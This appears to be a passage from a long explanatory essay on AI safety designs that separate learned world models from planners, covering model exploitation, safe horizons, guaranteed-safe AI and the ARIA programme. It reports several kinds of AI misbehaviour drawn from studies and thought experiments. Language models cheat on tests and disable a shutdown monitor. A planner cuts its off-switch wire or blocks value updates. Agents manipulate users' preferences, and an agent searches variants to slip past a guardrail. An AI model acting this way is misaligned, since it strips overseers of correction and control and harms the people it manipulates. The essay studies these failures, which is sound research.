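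In one of Hudson's grid-world experiments, agents had to accept an authorised shutdown signal but disable an unauthorised one. Agents with the transformed goal usually did this, while agents under standard training, with or without bonuses for accepting updates, almost never did. Hudson also gave three language models programming tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. Hudson warned them that a monitor would shut them down if it detected this intention, but gave them a way to disable it. When told to pass the tests, the models disabled the monitor 73% of the time. When the prompt described the transformed goal instead, the rate fell to 1%, though the models still cheated on about 92% of tasks. This experiment shows that models can follow a description of such a goal, which is weaker evidence than training a planner to have it.

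*ShutdownMod* (2026) provides a more general test of whether agents accept shutdown. It inserts a shutdown request into a recorded task and observes what the agent does next. Agents that did not comply gave reasons that included the importance of finishing the task and doubts about who had sent the request. A planning model in which shutdown has no effect would remove the first reason but not the second. To address doubts about the sender, the test provides signed requests that the agent can verify.

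## When the planner exploits errors in the model

Holtman's designers know where their planning model is false because they made it so deliberately. A learned model also contains unintended errors, and the planner's search tends to find them. In what researchers call *model exploitation*, the planner chooses a worse plan because the world model wrongly rates it as better.

A model can rate almost every plan correctly and still lead the planner to a bad one. Suppose one plan is worth 10, and the model rates it correctly. The other plans are worthless, but the model has a 0.5% chance of rating each one at 12. If the planner compares the good plan with 10 others, it has a 5% chance of finding and choosing an overrated one. With 100 others the chance is 39%, and with 1,000 it is over 99%. The model is equally accurate in each case, but a wider search finds more overrated plans.

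Hibbard's planner would search an enormous number of futures for the one that simulated people rate highest. It could therefore exploit the model's mistakes about what people want as easily as its mistakes about physics.

### An agent that won the wrong game

In an early example, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*) trained a world model on a version of the video game Doom in which monsters shoot fireballs at the player. A small controller then learned to play entirely inside the model's predictions. It learned to move in ways that kept the monsters from firing and extinguished fireballs as they began to form. Nothing in the real game works like this, as *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such a controller usually reaches situations far from the training data, where the model is wrong.

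The preprint *World Models* (2018) uses a setting called the temperature to control how random the predicted game is. At a temperature of 0.1, the monsters never fired, whatever the agent did. Controllers trained at that temperature usually got a perfect score of 2,100 in the predicted game, but did worse in the real game than an agent acting at random.

Raising the temperature made the model harder to exploit, but too high a temperature made the predicted game too hard to learn. Ha and Schmidhuber compared temperatures by testing the resulting controllers in the real game. Failed tests are harmless in Doom, but a planner for human society could not be tuned this way because its failures could harm people.

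### A proof that reversals exist

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives the problem a mathematical definition. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and J(π) is the total discounted reward that policy π can expect. A model is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, that it ranks in the wrong order:

J_real(π) > J_real(π′), but J_model(π′) > J_model(π)

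The paper proves that such a pair exists for almost any imperfect model, under three conditions:

1. Neither reality nor the model gives all policies the same value.
2. They don't rank all the policies identically.
3. The set of policies includes some region in which every action probability can vary slightly.

To see why, picture each policy as a point on a map, with its value as the height of the ground. Reality and the model give two landscapes over the same map. If their uphill directions differ anywhere, some small step goes up in one landscape and down in the other, so the policies before and after that step form a reversed pair. The paper shows that if the uphill directions agree everywhere, the two landscapes rank all policies identically, which the second condition excludes.

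This proves less than the title suggests, because a reversed pair can exist without affecting the planner's choice. The theorem holds even for policies that are all within some small margin of the best, but a wrong choice among those loses no more than that margin. The theorem also assumes finitely many states and actions. There are then only finitely many policies that always take one fixed action in each state, as Hibbard's argmax rule does, and the paper has no general result for finite sets of policies.

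### How far ahead a planner can safely look

Since small reversals are nearly unavoidable, the paper examines when large ones are impossible. It assumes that the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1. The model's worst error, δ, is the largest difference between the model's probability and the true probability that the next state falls in a given set, across all states, actions and sets of possible next states. The 
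size of reversal that the designers will tolerate is ε. A reversal counts only if one policy is better by more than ε in reality and the other is better by more than ε in the model.

No such reversal can occur if the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is at most

H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

The paper calls H the *safe horizon*. If ε is 1, the most a planner can earn in one step, the formula simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ.

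| Worst error of the model, δ | Safe horizon, H, when ε = 1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 11 |
| 0.0001 | 101 |
| 0.000001 | 1,001 |

Making the model a hundred times more accurate therefore extends the safe horizon only about tenfold.

The paper uses an example that amounts to a machine with two levers to show that the limit is exact. The machine earns 1 at each step while it works. One lever is safe and the other has a 1% chance of breaking the machine for good each time it is pulled, but the model has the two mixed up. With an effective horizon of 11, the safe lever is worth 11 and the risky one 10, so choosing the wrong lever loses 1. With an effective horizon of 101, the safe lever is worth 101 and the risky one 50.5. The model's error is the same size in both cases, but the planner with the longer horizon loses half of what it could have earned.

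This conflicts with Hibbard's advice to keep γ close to 1 so that the agent still gives weight to distant disasters. At γ = 0.99 the effective horizon is 100, so a guarantee at ε = 1 requires a model whose worst error is about one in 10,000.

Designers would also struggle to measure δ, because it is the worst error over all states and actions, including those missing from the history. Tests on recorded data mostly measure the average error on familiar ones. If the model assigns probability 1 to the wrong outcome for even one unrecorded action, δ is 1 and the safe horizon is 2, however accurate the model is elsewhere.

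### Searching longer and doing worse

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, tested how often a planner ends up with a bad plan. They used three publicly released world models, DINO-WM, LeWM and JEPA-WM, on six simulated tasks, including steering through a door between two rooms and moving a cube with a robot arm. Their main planner used the *cross-entropy method*, the same kind of repeated sampling and narrowing that V-JEPA 2-AC uses, and sampled 300 action sequences in each of 30 rounds.

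The researchers carried out the planner's plan after every round, starting from the same position each time. On Wall, one of the two-room tasks, the success rate with DINO-WM rose to 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. Meanwhile, the *predicted cost*, the model's estimate of how far the plan would end from the goal, kept falling. The planner found a working plan for 122 of the 148 problems at some point in the search, but its final plan failed on 64 of those.

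The search went wrong because it increasingly selected plans because of errors in the model. At round 10, on average, 85% of the difference in predicted cost between two candidate plans was real. By round 20, only 44% was.

Tian and colleagues ran the same test on 13 combinations of world model, task and planner, some of which used a second sampling method called MPPI. In seven combinations, the final plan failed on between 14% and 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8% of such problems, and in two of those six it failed on none. Model exploitation is therefore common in these systems but far from universal.

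The model's own predictions barely helped to identify the bad plans. Each score was judged by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen bad plan as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Predicted cost got 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on the cube task, while the best of several scores for detecting unfamiliar predictions got 0.56 and 0.63, respectively. This makes sense, because the planner had selected each plan for its successful-looking predicted future.

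On Wall, the researchers traced the problem to a mistake in the released training data. The agent in the images moved two units for each unit of action, while the recorded positions showed it moving one. The model learned both rates, and the planner exploited this by choosing actions that were too large. The model had still passed its ordinary accuracy check.

### What the common remedies assume

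The Wall task allows a direct comparison of several remedies, all applied to a single search without any replanning.

| Method on Wall | Success rate of the final plan |
|---|---|
| Standard planner, 30 rounds | 39% |
| Limiting actions to the range in the training data | 52% |
| Stopping the search early | 56% |
| Penalising disagreement among five models | 61% |
| Round-trip check | 76% |
| Retraining the model on corrected data | 82–85% |

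Limiting the actions helps only if bad plans contain unusual actions. On the cube task, only 3% of actions were outside the recorded range, and the limit slightly lowered the success rate. The planner had combined ordinary actions into sequences whose outcomes the model mispredicted.

Using several models (an *ensemble*) relies on the models disagreeing where they are wrong. But models trained on the same data can share a mistake. Five models of the hospital would do so if they all learned from records that left out how ill the patients were. Hibbard's learner returns a single program, so his planner has no other model to compare it with. The full posterior that Bengio wants would include models that disagree.

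*Pessimistic planning* counts uncertainty against a plan. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* describes two versions. The first, robust planning, chooses the plan with the best worst case over a set of possible models, which helps only if one of them is close to the truth. The second, MOReL, treats any step where the model's predictions are very uncertain as a dead end. This keeps the planner near the recorded data, so it also rules out good plans that nobody has tried.

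A short horizon leaves less time for errors to build up, and the paper cites work by Nan Jiang and colleagues showing that planners shouldn't look as far ahead when data are scarce. Replanning after every few actions also helps, because the planner starts again from what has actually happened. With replanning and shorter searches, the standard planner solved 88% of the Wall problems. But replanning helps only if the agent can recover from its first mistake, as it can when it ends up on the wrong side of a wall but not when it has caused a blackout.

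Tian and colleagues' own remedy, the *round-trip check*, tests whether a plan's actions match the states predicted for it. The world models predict one state for every five actions. A small extra network estimates the sum of those five actions from two consecutive predicted states. If the plan's actions have a different sum, the planner penalises the plan. The check added at most 3.1% to planning time and did not require retraining the world model. Its largest gain was with MPPI and JEPA-WM on Wall, where the success rate rose from 56% to 94%.

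This check assumes that actions add up in a simple way, which is roughly true of movements across a room but less so of the forces on a robot's joints. On a task involving joint forces, success rose only from 37% to 41%. The check also brought no significant improvement for the six combinations that had already lost few problems without it. And since the extra network learns from the same data as the world model, it would probably miss an error that both had learned, such as the prediction that the hospital's drug kills.

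A planner can presumably also find plans that pass the check but still exploit the model's errors. When the researchers doubled the search on Wall to 60 rounds, success with the check fell from 76% to 65%. This was still far better than the 28% without the check, but the drop suggests that a penalty that works against one planner may fail against a more powerful one.

All of these remedies deal with errors that arise during learning. Somebody could also cause errors deliberately, since small changes to a camera image can make a world model wrong about where the agent is or what its actions do. Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues (2026) reduced this effect in *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* by making the part of the model that processes the image more robust.

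### Proving that a plan is safe

A more ambitious approach is to require a proof before the planner acts. David Dalrymple, known as davidad, proposed one such approach, the *open agency architecture*. People would use advanced AI to help build a detailed simulation of the world, then train an AI inside it and formally verify that the AI avoids catastrophic outcomes.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to a family of designs with three parts. A world model predicts the effects of the AI's outputs, a *safety specification* defines mathematically which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of harm, that people can check. The AI that proposes the plan can be a neural network that people can't interpret, because the guarantee comes from checking its output.

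The guarantee applies to the world model, so its value depends on how well the model matches reality. The paper gives a simple formula for this. If a plan is provably safe in the model for n steps, and the model is wrong with a probability of at most p at each step, the plan is safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − p)^n

For a plan of 1,000 steps, an error rate of 0.1% per step guarantees only a 37% chance of no errors, while 0.01% guarantees 90%. Model exploitation makes this error rate harder to establish, because the planner may choose the very steps at which the model is wrong. Measuring the rate in typical situations therefore isn't enough. The limit on the error rate has to hold for whatever plan the planner selects.

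Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0 to level 5 by how much assurance they could provide. At level 0 there is no explicit model. Level 1 is a trained simulator that nobody can read, such as the networks in current robot planners. Bengio's approach of learning a distribution over theories would reach level 2, or higher with additional checks. At level 3 human experts audit the whole model, at level 4 the model is proven to correctly simplify the laws of physics, and at level 5 the specification holds in every possible world.

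Critics doubt that anyone can build good enough models for the problems that matter. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that any proof will be about a severely simplified version of the world. His example is the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers verified that its software would run as designed. They had no proof that the lander would land safely, or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the software. He also expects AI to help more with proofs than with modelling and specification, which he thinks are the hardest parts.

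Nora Ammann, one of the paper's co-authors, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be correct without being exact. A model that gives only an upper limit for a temperature, such as 50 degrees, can support a proof even though it doesn't predict the temperature. Engineers call this a *sound overapproximation* because it allows for everything that could really happen, and perhaps for some things that couldn't. The drawback is that the verifier rejects some safe plans. Ammann's example is a test that rules out any virus with a protein that might let it enter human cells, which would also rule out some useful gene therapies.

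Ammann would add a monitor that compares predictions with what happens and switches to a simpler backup controller when they diverge. The verifier then only has to prove, a few steps at a time, that the system will stay in a state from which the backup can recover. This is a good approach for a power grid with a reliable backup, but it doesn't help with plans whose harm appears only after recovery has become impossible.

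In the comments, the AI researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds calls the whole approach "vaporware" and says it is ridiculous to claim that useful overapproximations are feasible. He likes the idea of monitoring, but says monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply to such doubts that an AI could carry out a complicated plan to seize control only if the world were predictable enough for the plan to work, and that people should then be able to build a sufficiently accurate model too. This doesn't seem to follow, because a dangerous planner needs accurate predictions for only one successful plan, while a verifier needs limits on the error for every plan it might approve. Even if the planner's model were accurate, people might not be able to understand it.

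Ammann accepts that guaranteed-safe methods suit areas with a solid scientific basis, such as electrical grids and supply chains, but not problems that depend on what particular people do, unless individual differences average out over a large population. This is the most serious limitation for Hibbard's design. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests giving the verifier a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring the plan to be safe for all of them. But if the sets include everything people might do, almost no plan could pass.

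### The British programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) originally planned to build such a system, a "gatekeeper" AI that would combine scientific world models with mathematical proofs to reduce the risks of other AI agents. ARIA hoped for safety guarantees like the ones people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation.

The programme has since narrowed its aims. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, said that frontier models were improving faster than he had expected. He had stopped the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI, because he now expected general models to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the £59 million programme also dropped the planned second phase of its work on physical systems, though existing projects would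 run to completion. Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Ammann replaced him as director.

Ammann's revised thesis, also titled *Safeguarded AI* (2026), moves £18 million from the cancelled strand into tools that help AI agents write models and proofs. Ammann now considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely. The first applications are in cybersecurity, with energy, transport and other physical systems to follow as the tools improve. The programme runs until the end of 2027. Software is a sensible place to start because its rules are written down, but the change postpones the hardest part of the original idea, a trustworthy model of the world outside the computer.

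### When a mistake leads to an instrumental action

The Doom agent and the pi machine fail for different reasons. The Doom agent made an *honest planning error*, meaning that it acted on a false prediction and a better model would have corrected its behaviour. The pi machine's model correctly predicts that people may switch the machine off and that cutting the wire prevents this, so a more accurate model would only help the machine find the right wire to cut.

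An error in the model can still produce an instrumental action. With γ at 0.9, cutting the wire is worth 9, and the machine chooses it if the estimated chance of being switched off at each computing step is above about 1.1%. Suppose the real chance is 1% but the model's estimate is 2%. The true value of computing is about 9.08, so a machine with an accurate model would leave the wire alone. In the faulty model, the best plan that begins with computing is worth only 8.92, so the machine cuts the wire.

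The safe horizon doesn't protect people in this case. The model's error is 0.01 and the effective horizon is 10, which is within the limit of 11 for ε = 1. By cutting the wire, the machine loses only about 0.08 of its own utility, so the reversal counts as negligible. The people lose their off switch, but ε doesn't measure that loss because the utility function doesn't include it.

Pessimism can have the same result. Suppose the chance of being switched off is 0.5% per step in four of five equally likely models and 2% in the fifth. Averaged over all five, computing is worth about 9.28, so a planner that uses the average leaves the wire alone. A planner that assumes the worst case uses the fifth model and cuts the wire. People are hard to predict, so a planner that avoids uncertainty may also have a reason to limit what they can do.

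Holtman's altered model would prevent both failures, because a press has no effect in his planning world, whatever its predicted probability.

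## What happens to the separation once the agent acts and relearns

Hibbard's two stages are fully separate only until the planner starts acting. The planner includes the model learner's formula as well as its own, and periodically fits a new world model to everything recorded so far. Hibbard confirmed in 2019 that it might do this at every time step. In that case, a single agent alternates between learning and acting, and the surrogate agents are no longer used.

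The first model is learned from a limited record with limited computing power, and its errors carry over into the utility function that the planner computes from it. In Hibbard's example, an agent mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots itself in the head while trying to dry its hair. Relearning from a longer history should correct some errors, and it also lets the planner keep up with changes in what people want.

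### Two rounds in a small town

Suppose a planner suggests how people in a town should spend their evenings, either out with friends or at home with a chatbot. Its utility is the average rating people give their evenings. In the first round, surrogate agents make the suggestions at random for a year. People rate evenings out at 0.8 and chatbot evenings at 0.7, and the learner fits a model to this record.

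The planner then takes over and suggests the chatbot every evening for a year. People lose touch with their friends and come to rate chatbot evenings at 0.95. In the second round, the learner receives the records of both years and correctly infers that people now love talking to the chatbot.

Three of the four premises behind Hibbard's safety proof hold in both rounds. The fourth, that nothing else in the system is optimising, fails in the second round because the planner is optimising. The planner chose the actions recorded in the second year of data, so the data are fixed within each round but not across rounds. A more accurate learner wouldn't help, since the model it learns in the second round is already correct.

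Published forecasts can also influence the data for later models, but a planner searches for the actions with the effects it values most.

The second year's record is also less informative. The surrogates suggested both kinds of evening, but the planner suggested only the chatbot, so the learner has no direct evidence of how people would now rate an evening with friends. The hospital that gave its drug to every severe patient had the same gap in its records.

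### Old values or new ones

People initially preferred evenings out, but the planner may still suggest the chatbot, depending on whose ratings it uses for the second year.

Suppose that after a year of evenings out, people's tastes drift slightly on their own, and they now rate evenings out at 0.75 and chatbot evenings at 0.8. A planner that still used the old ratings would keep sending them out, and over decades its choices could end up far from what anyone wanted. Hibbard therefore wants the utility function updated. But a planner that foresees the update may have a reason to influence or prevent it.

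The table gives the total utility that three kinds of planner expect over the two years, without discounting. Blocking the update costs 0.02.

| How the planner scores the second year | Evenings out first, accept update | Evenings out first, block update | Chatbot first, accept update |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the ratings in force that year | 1.60 | 1.58 | 1.65 |
| By today's ratings, foreseeing its changed behaviour | 1.50 | 1.58 | 1.40 |
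| By today's ratings, assuming unchanged behaviour | 1.60 | 1.58 | 1.50 |

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) calls these three ways of valuing the future "hedonistic", "realistic" and "ignorant". The hedonistic planner gives up 0.1 in the first year to make people easier to please in the second. The realistic planner predicts that after the update it would suggest the chatbot, which today's people rate at only 0.7, so it blocks the update. The ignorant planner assumes it will keep acting on today's ratings, so it sees no benefit in blocking the update.

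Hibbard's planner uses the ratings of present people, which rules out the hedonistic calculation. Its formulas do not account for the update, because they assume that every later action will maximise the present utility function. But a good world model would include the planner's own computer, and Hibbard concedes that the planner might conclude that it should remove the updates from its own definition. He notes that Stuart Armstrong calls a case of this problem "motivated value selection". Hibbard prefers to describe it as an inconsistency between an agent's utility function and its definition, since an agent that maximises utility under any constraint can gain by removing the constraint.

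An ignorant planner is convenient but can damage itself. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* identifies this as the main risk for ignorant agents, because they expect to go on behaving as before whatever they do to their own programs. Holtman's terminal agent ignores future changes to its reward function in much the same way. The paper finds that only realistic agents perform well when they can modify themselves. However, the foresight that protects a realistic agent from damaging itself also gives it a reason to resist its designers' updates.

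Hibbard suggests that the people on the current list of those whose ratings count decide by consensus who counts as human for the next list, so that new kinds of beings can join. A planner that foresees this process could try to influence it too.

### Why an ideal agent would not modify itself

In his 2012 article on model-based utility functions, Hibbard also proved that agents able to change their own utility functions will not choose to do so "under some usual assumptions". His book gives a version of the proof in which a policy selects two things after each history: an action, and the policy that will make the next choice. The ideal policy, π*, selects the pair with the highest value under the current utility function. Hibbard makes three assumptions:

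- The environment can affect the agent only through its observations and actions.
- The agent has enough computing power to calculate the values exactly.
- It changes policy only for a strict improvement.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that after some history, π* would switch to a different policy, π′, because π′ has a strictly higher value. An action's value is an average over the possible observations, so π′ must do better than π* after at least one of them. The current utility at that point is the same under both policies, so π′ can be better only if it selects a better action or a better successor. But π* always selects the best pair of action and successor, so no such π′ exists.

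The result makes sense because the agent judges every alternative by its current utility function. If a planner scores evenings out using today's ratings, adopting new ratings offers no gain by today's ratings.

Hibbard points out that the proposition doesn't cover his own scheduled updates. It applies only to changes that the agent selects because they raise its utility, and the schedule changes the utility function regardless. Improvements to the world model also fall outside the proof. The planner can't use its old model's predictions to judge a more accurate model, so the learner has to compare the two models against the past record.

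The proposition poses a difficulty for a design that depends on updates. If an ideal agent keeps its utility function because any other would lead to worse choices by its current standard, it has the same reason to cancel scheduled updates that will replace that function.

### Agents that model themselves

No real agent meets Hibbard's assumptions, because real agents have limited computing power and run on hardware that people and other machines can damage, copy or alter. Hibbard's three formulas for acting can't adequately represent either problem. A planner can't use its present computer to work out what it would decide with a better one, at least not before it has to act.

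Hibbard's solution, in the book and in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, is an agent that learns a model of its own value calculations. For each past action, it computes the discounted utility of what followed, then learns to predict this value for possible next actions. It takes the action with the highest predicted value, without searching a tree of futures. If adding memory led to higher values before, the agent can predict that adding more will do so again. Hibbard compares this to chess programs, whose strength rises with search depth regularly enough that people can estimate an improved program's strength before building it.

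The agent needs experience of such changes, so Hibbard adds a third stage. After the model learner has finished, designers put the self-modelling agent through upgrades, damage and random actions, and it learns how they affect its values. It chooses its own actions only in the last stage.

The agent can choose some of those actions at random so that a rival can't predict them. In the game of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. A rival with enough computing power can learn to predict a player that follows fixed rules, and then win every time. A player that chooses heads or tails with equal probability wins half its games on average, whatever the rival does.

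Self-modelling also changes how the agent treats updates. The agent judges each past action by the values people held just before that action, so the procedure it learns to predict already includes changes in human values. Hibbard argues that the agent then has no built-in updates that conflict with the actions it chooses. He considers this design better than adding updates to a planner with a fixed utility function. However, he doesn't prove that the agent will never interfere with its own program.

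Updated values could again reward the agent for making people easier to please, so Hibbard adds a filter. It compares how people from before an action and people from afterwards rate what followed it. Under the strictest version, if the later people ever give higher ratings, the action's value becomes 0. Two looser versions use the average difference or its trend over time. In the town, people rated chatbot evenings at 0.7 before the chatbot year and 0.95 after it, so suggesting the chatbot would score 0. The rating for evenings out fell from 0.8 to 0.75 after a year of them, so suggesting them would keep its value.

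This would stop the manipulation in the example, but it could also prevent teaching. People who learn to read may come to value reading more, and the filter would then give the lessons a value of 0. Hibbard expects a good AI system to improve education and expects education to change people's values, so his filter could block some of the benefits he hopes for.

The self-modelling agent also departs far from the original separation, because it learns the value of actions from the results of its own behaviour. Hibbard likens it to DeepMind's Atari player, a reinforcement-learning system. The main difference is that its values come from modelled people rather than a reward signal.

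Hibbard doubts that anyone can prove an agent in the real world will act as its designers intended, and recommends estimating the probability of failure and reducing it. Designers can leave out actions that directly rewrite the agent's program, but they can't list every indirect way to change it, such as building another agent to do the rewriting. He also warns against building in self-protection, because the agent might disable people as a precaution. His full proposal has eight mechanisms, and he admits that anything so complex probably contains errors.

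### Does every capable agent contain a world model?

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that is good enough at a wide enough range of tasks must contain a world model. Designers therefore can't avoid the difficulty of maintaining the separation by training such an agent without one.

Their theorem concerns an agent that receives a goal made up of as many as n steps, such as reaching one state and then another. It can see the full state of its environment. The environment has finitely many states, every state is reachable from every other, and the rules don't change. The agent may fail sometimes, but its chance of success must be at least (1 − f) times the best achievable chance, where f is its maximum failure rate. Anyone who can observe what the agent does when given different goals can then estimate P, the probability that an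 action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − f))]

The method is to give the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and see which it pursues. Suppose a lever switches on a lamp 30% of the time. In a simple version of the test, the agent's first action commits it to aiming for the lamp to come on either more than k times in 100 pulls or at most k times. An ideal agent picks "more than k" when k is 29 and "at most k" when k is 30. The value of k at which it switches reveals the lever's probability without anyone asking the agent for a prediction.

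If an agent has a failure rate of 10%, the bound on the error for an event with a probability of one half is about 0.105 when the agent can handle goals of 51 steps, and about 0.0105 when it can handle 5,001. The bound is much weaker for rare events, relative to their probability. At 51 steps, the error for an event with a probability of 1 in 1,000 could be as large as 0.0067, nearly seven times the probability. An agent can therefore be competent by this standard without having learned about a rare disaster.

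The result doesn't extend to purely short-sighted agents. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals it must reach at the next step, nobody can recover the probabilities from its behaviour. Such an agent can choose the better of two levers without having an estimate of how often either works.

In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the researchers recovered the probabilities with a low average error even though the agents failed completely at some goals. The average error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals, at about the rate the theorem suggests. This makes the result more credible for imperfect agents, but the test environment was tiny.

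Training an agent end to end, instead of in two stages, therefore still produces a world model, but the model is implicit in the agent, where designers can't easily inspect it or alter it as Holtman does. Richens and colleagues hope that people could extract the model and use it to check the agent's plans. But extraction depends on the agent pursuing the goals it receives, so the extracted model might be inaccurate if the agent deliberately failed at some of them.

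The theorem doesn't show that a world model must contain an agent, so a predictor without goals remains possible. It also doesn't show that an agent plans with its implicit model, and it gives no reason to think that a separate model and planner would be safer or would stay separate. If anything, Richens and colleagues' discussion suggests that the two could easily be combined, because an accurate world model can be used to find good plans for any well-defined goal without further experience of the world.

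### Will people leave a predictor alone?

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, presented this possibility as hopeful in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012). He distinguished *tool AI* from *agent AI*. Both calculate which action would maximise some quantity. An agent then carries out the action, whereas a tool displays the action, its likely effects and some alternatives, and leaves the decision to a person. Google Maps, for example, finds a fast route but doesn't drive the car. Karnofsky thought that even very powerful AI might be a tool, and that the institute had neglected this option.

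Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, argued in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that Google Maps is safe to follow because travel time is a simple criterion and drivers can judge a route for themselves, but that a plan to cure a disease might have millions of consequences. The tool would have to select which ones to show, and selecting them well would require information about what people care about. He thought removing the last step, in which the machine acts, would leave much of the original problem unsolved.

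Yudkowsky's objection applies to Hibbard's planner even if the planner only gives advice. It applies less clearly to the model learner, which doesn't recommend anything, but the learner's report becomes dangerous when somebody searches it for plans.

Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that people will turn AI tools into agents because agents are worth more. For example, a trading program that waits for a person to approve each trade loses to one that doesn't. He also argued that agents will become more intelligent than tools, because they can choose what data to collect, what to focus on and how to use their computing time. A company or country that kept to tools would therefore fall behind.

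Eric Drexler defended separation in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected advanced AI to consist of many services, each with a limited task, including some that develop other services. One system could propose plans, another could criticise them, and people could choose among them. On this view, even automating AI research doesn't require a single agent with long-term goals of its own. A service can also learn by trial and error during development and, once in use, pursue only its assigned task.

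Drexler gives good reasons to think that separation is technically possible, while Branwen's argument is about what competition rewards. Recent practice supports Branwen's argument. According to *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026), present agents combine a fixed language model with a general-purpose computer through software called a *harness*. The model requests a program, the computer runs it, and the result is added to the agent's record before its next action. This repeats until the agent stops. Developers often train such models for agentic work too, so they aren't pure predictors, but the loop is ordinary software that anyone could attach to a pure predictor.

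### Agents built on the Scientist AI

Fornasiere and colleagues describe agency as a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and *affordances*, meaning the ways a system can affect the world. The Scientist AI is meant to be highly intelligent, with limited goal-directedness and affordances. But whoever deploys the predictor can supply both by giving a harness an objective and internet access.

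Bengio and colleagues exclude the safety of such agents from their guarantees but allow some agency in the surrounding scaffold. LawZero describes separate, auditable code that handles actions such as searching and using tools. Bengio and colleagues leave more capable forms of agency to future work.

LawZero also proposes using the predictor as a guardrail for other companies' agents. In an example from *AI Safety*, an agent proposes installing a software patch, and the predictor first estimates the likely benefits, harms and uncertainty. A guardrail on answers can withhold a risky one, but an agent may need something safe to do instead. A self-driving car on a motorway, for example, can't stop choosing actions. Bengio and colleagues therefore say agents need a cautious default action or policy.

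An agent that searches for plans could also undermine the argument that dangerous predictors are rare, because it could coordinate the necessary errors itself. Suppose a harmful plan has ten steps, and the guardrail wrongly approves 1% of harmful proposals, with independent errors. A fixed plan has a 0.01^10, or 10^−20, chance of getting through. But if the agent can try 1,000 variants of each step, it has a better than 99.9% chance of finding an approved variant for all ten, even if the predictor has no hidden goal.

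Relearning adds a further difficulty because later training runs may use observations made after deployment. An agent built on the predictor might have a reason to manipulate those observations if a different predictor would help it reach its goal. Its actions could then shape the next dataset, as the planner's suggestions did in the town.

When Bengio launched LawZero, he said he aimed to explore how the Scientist AI could serve as a foundation for safe agents. In July 2026, LawZero described agentic extensions as one direction of its current research. A November article, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, still presented the system as an honest AI that would act as a guardrail for other AIs. As of late 2026, LawZero does not appear to have published a comparable safety case for agents built on the predictor.
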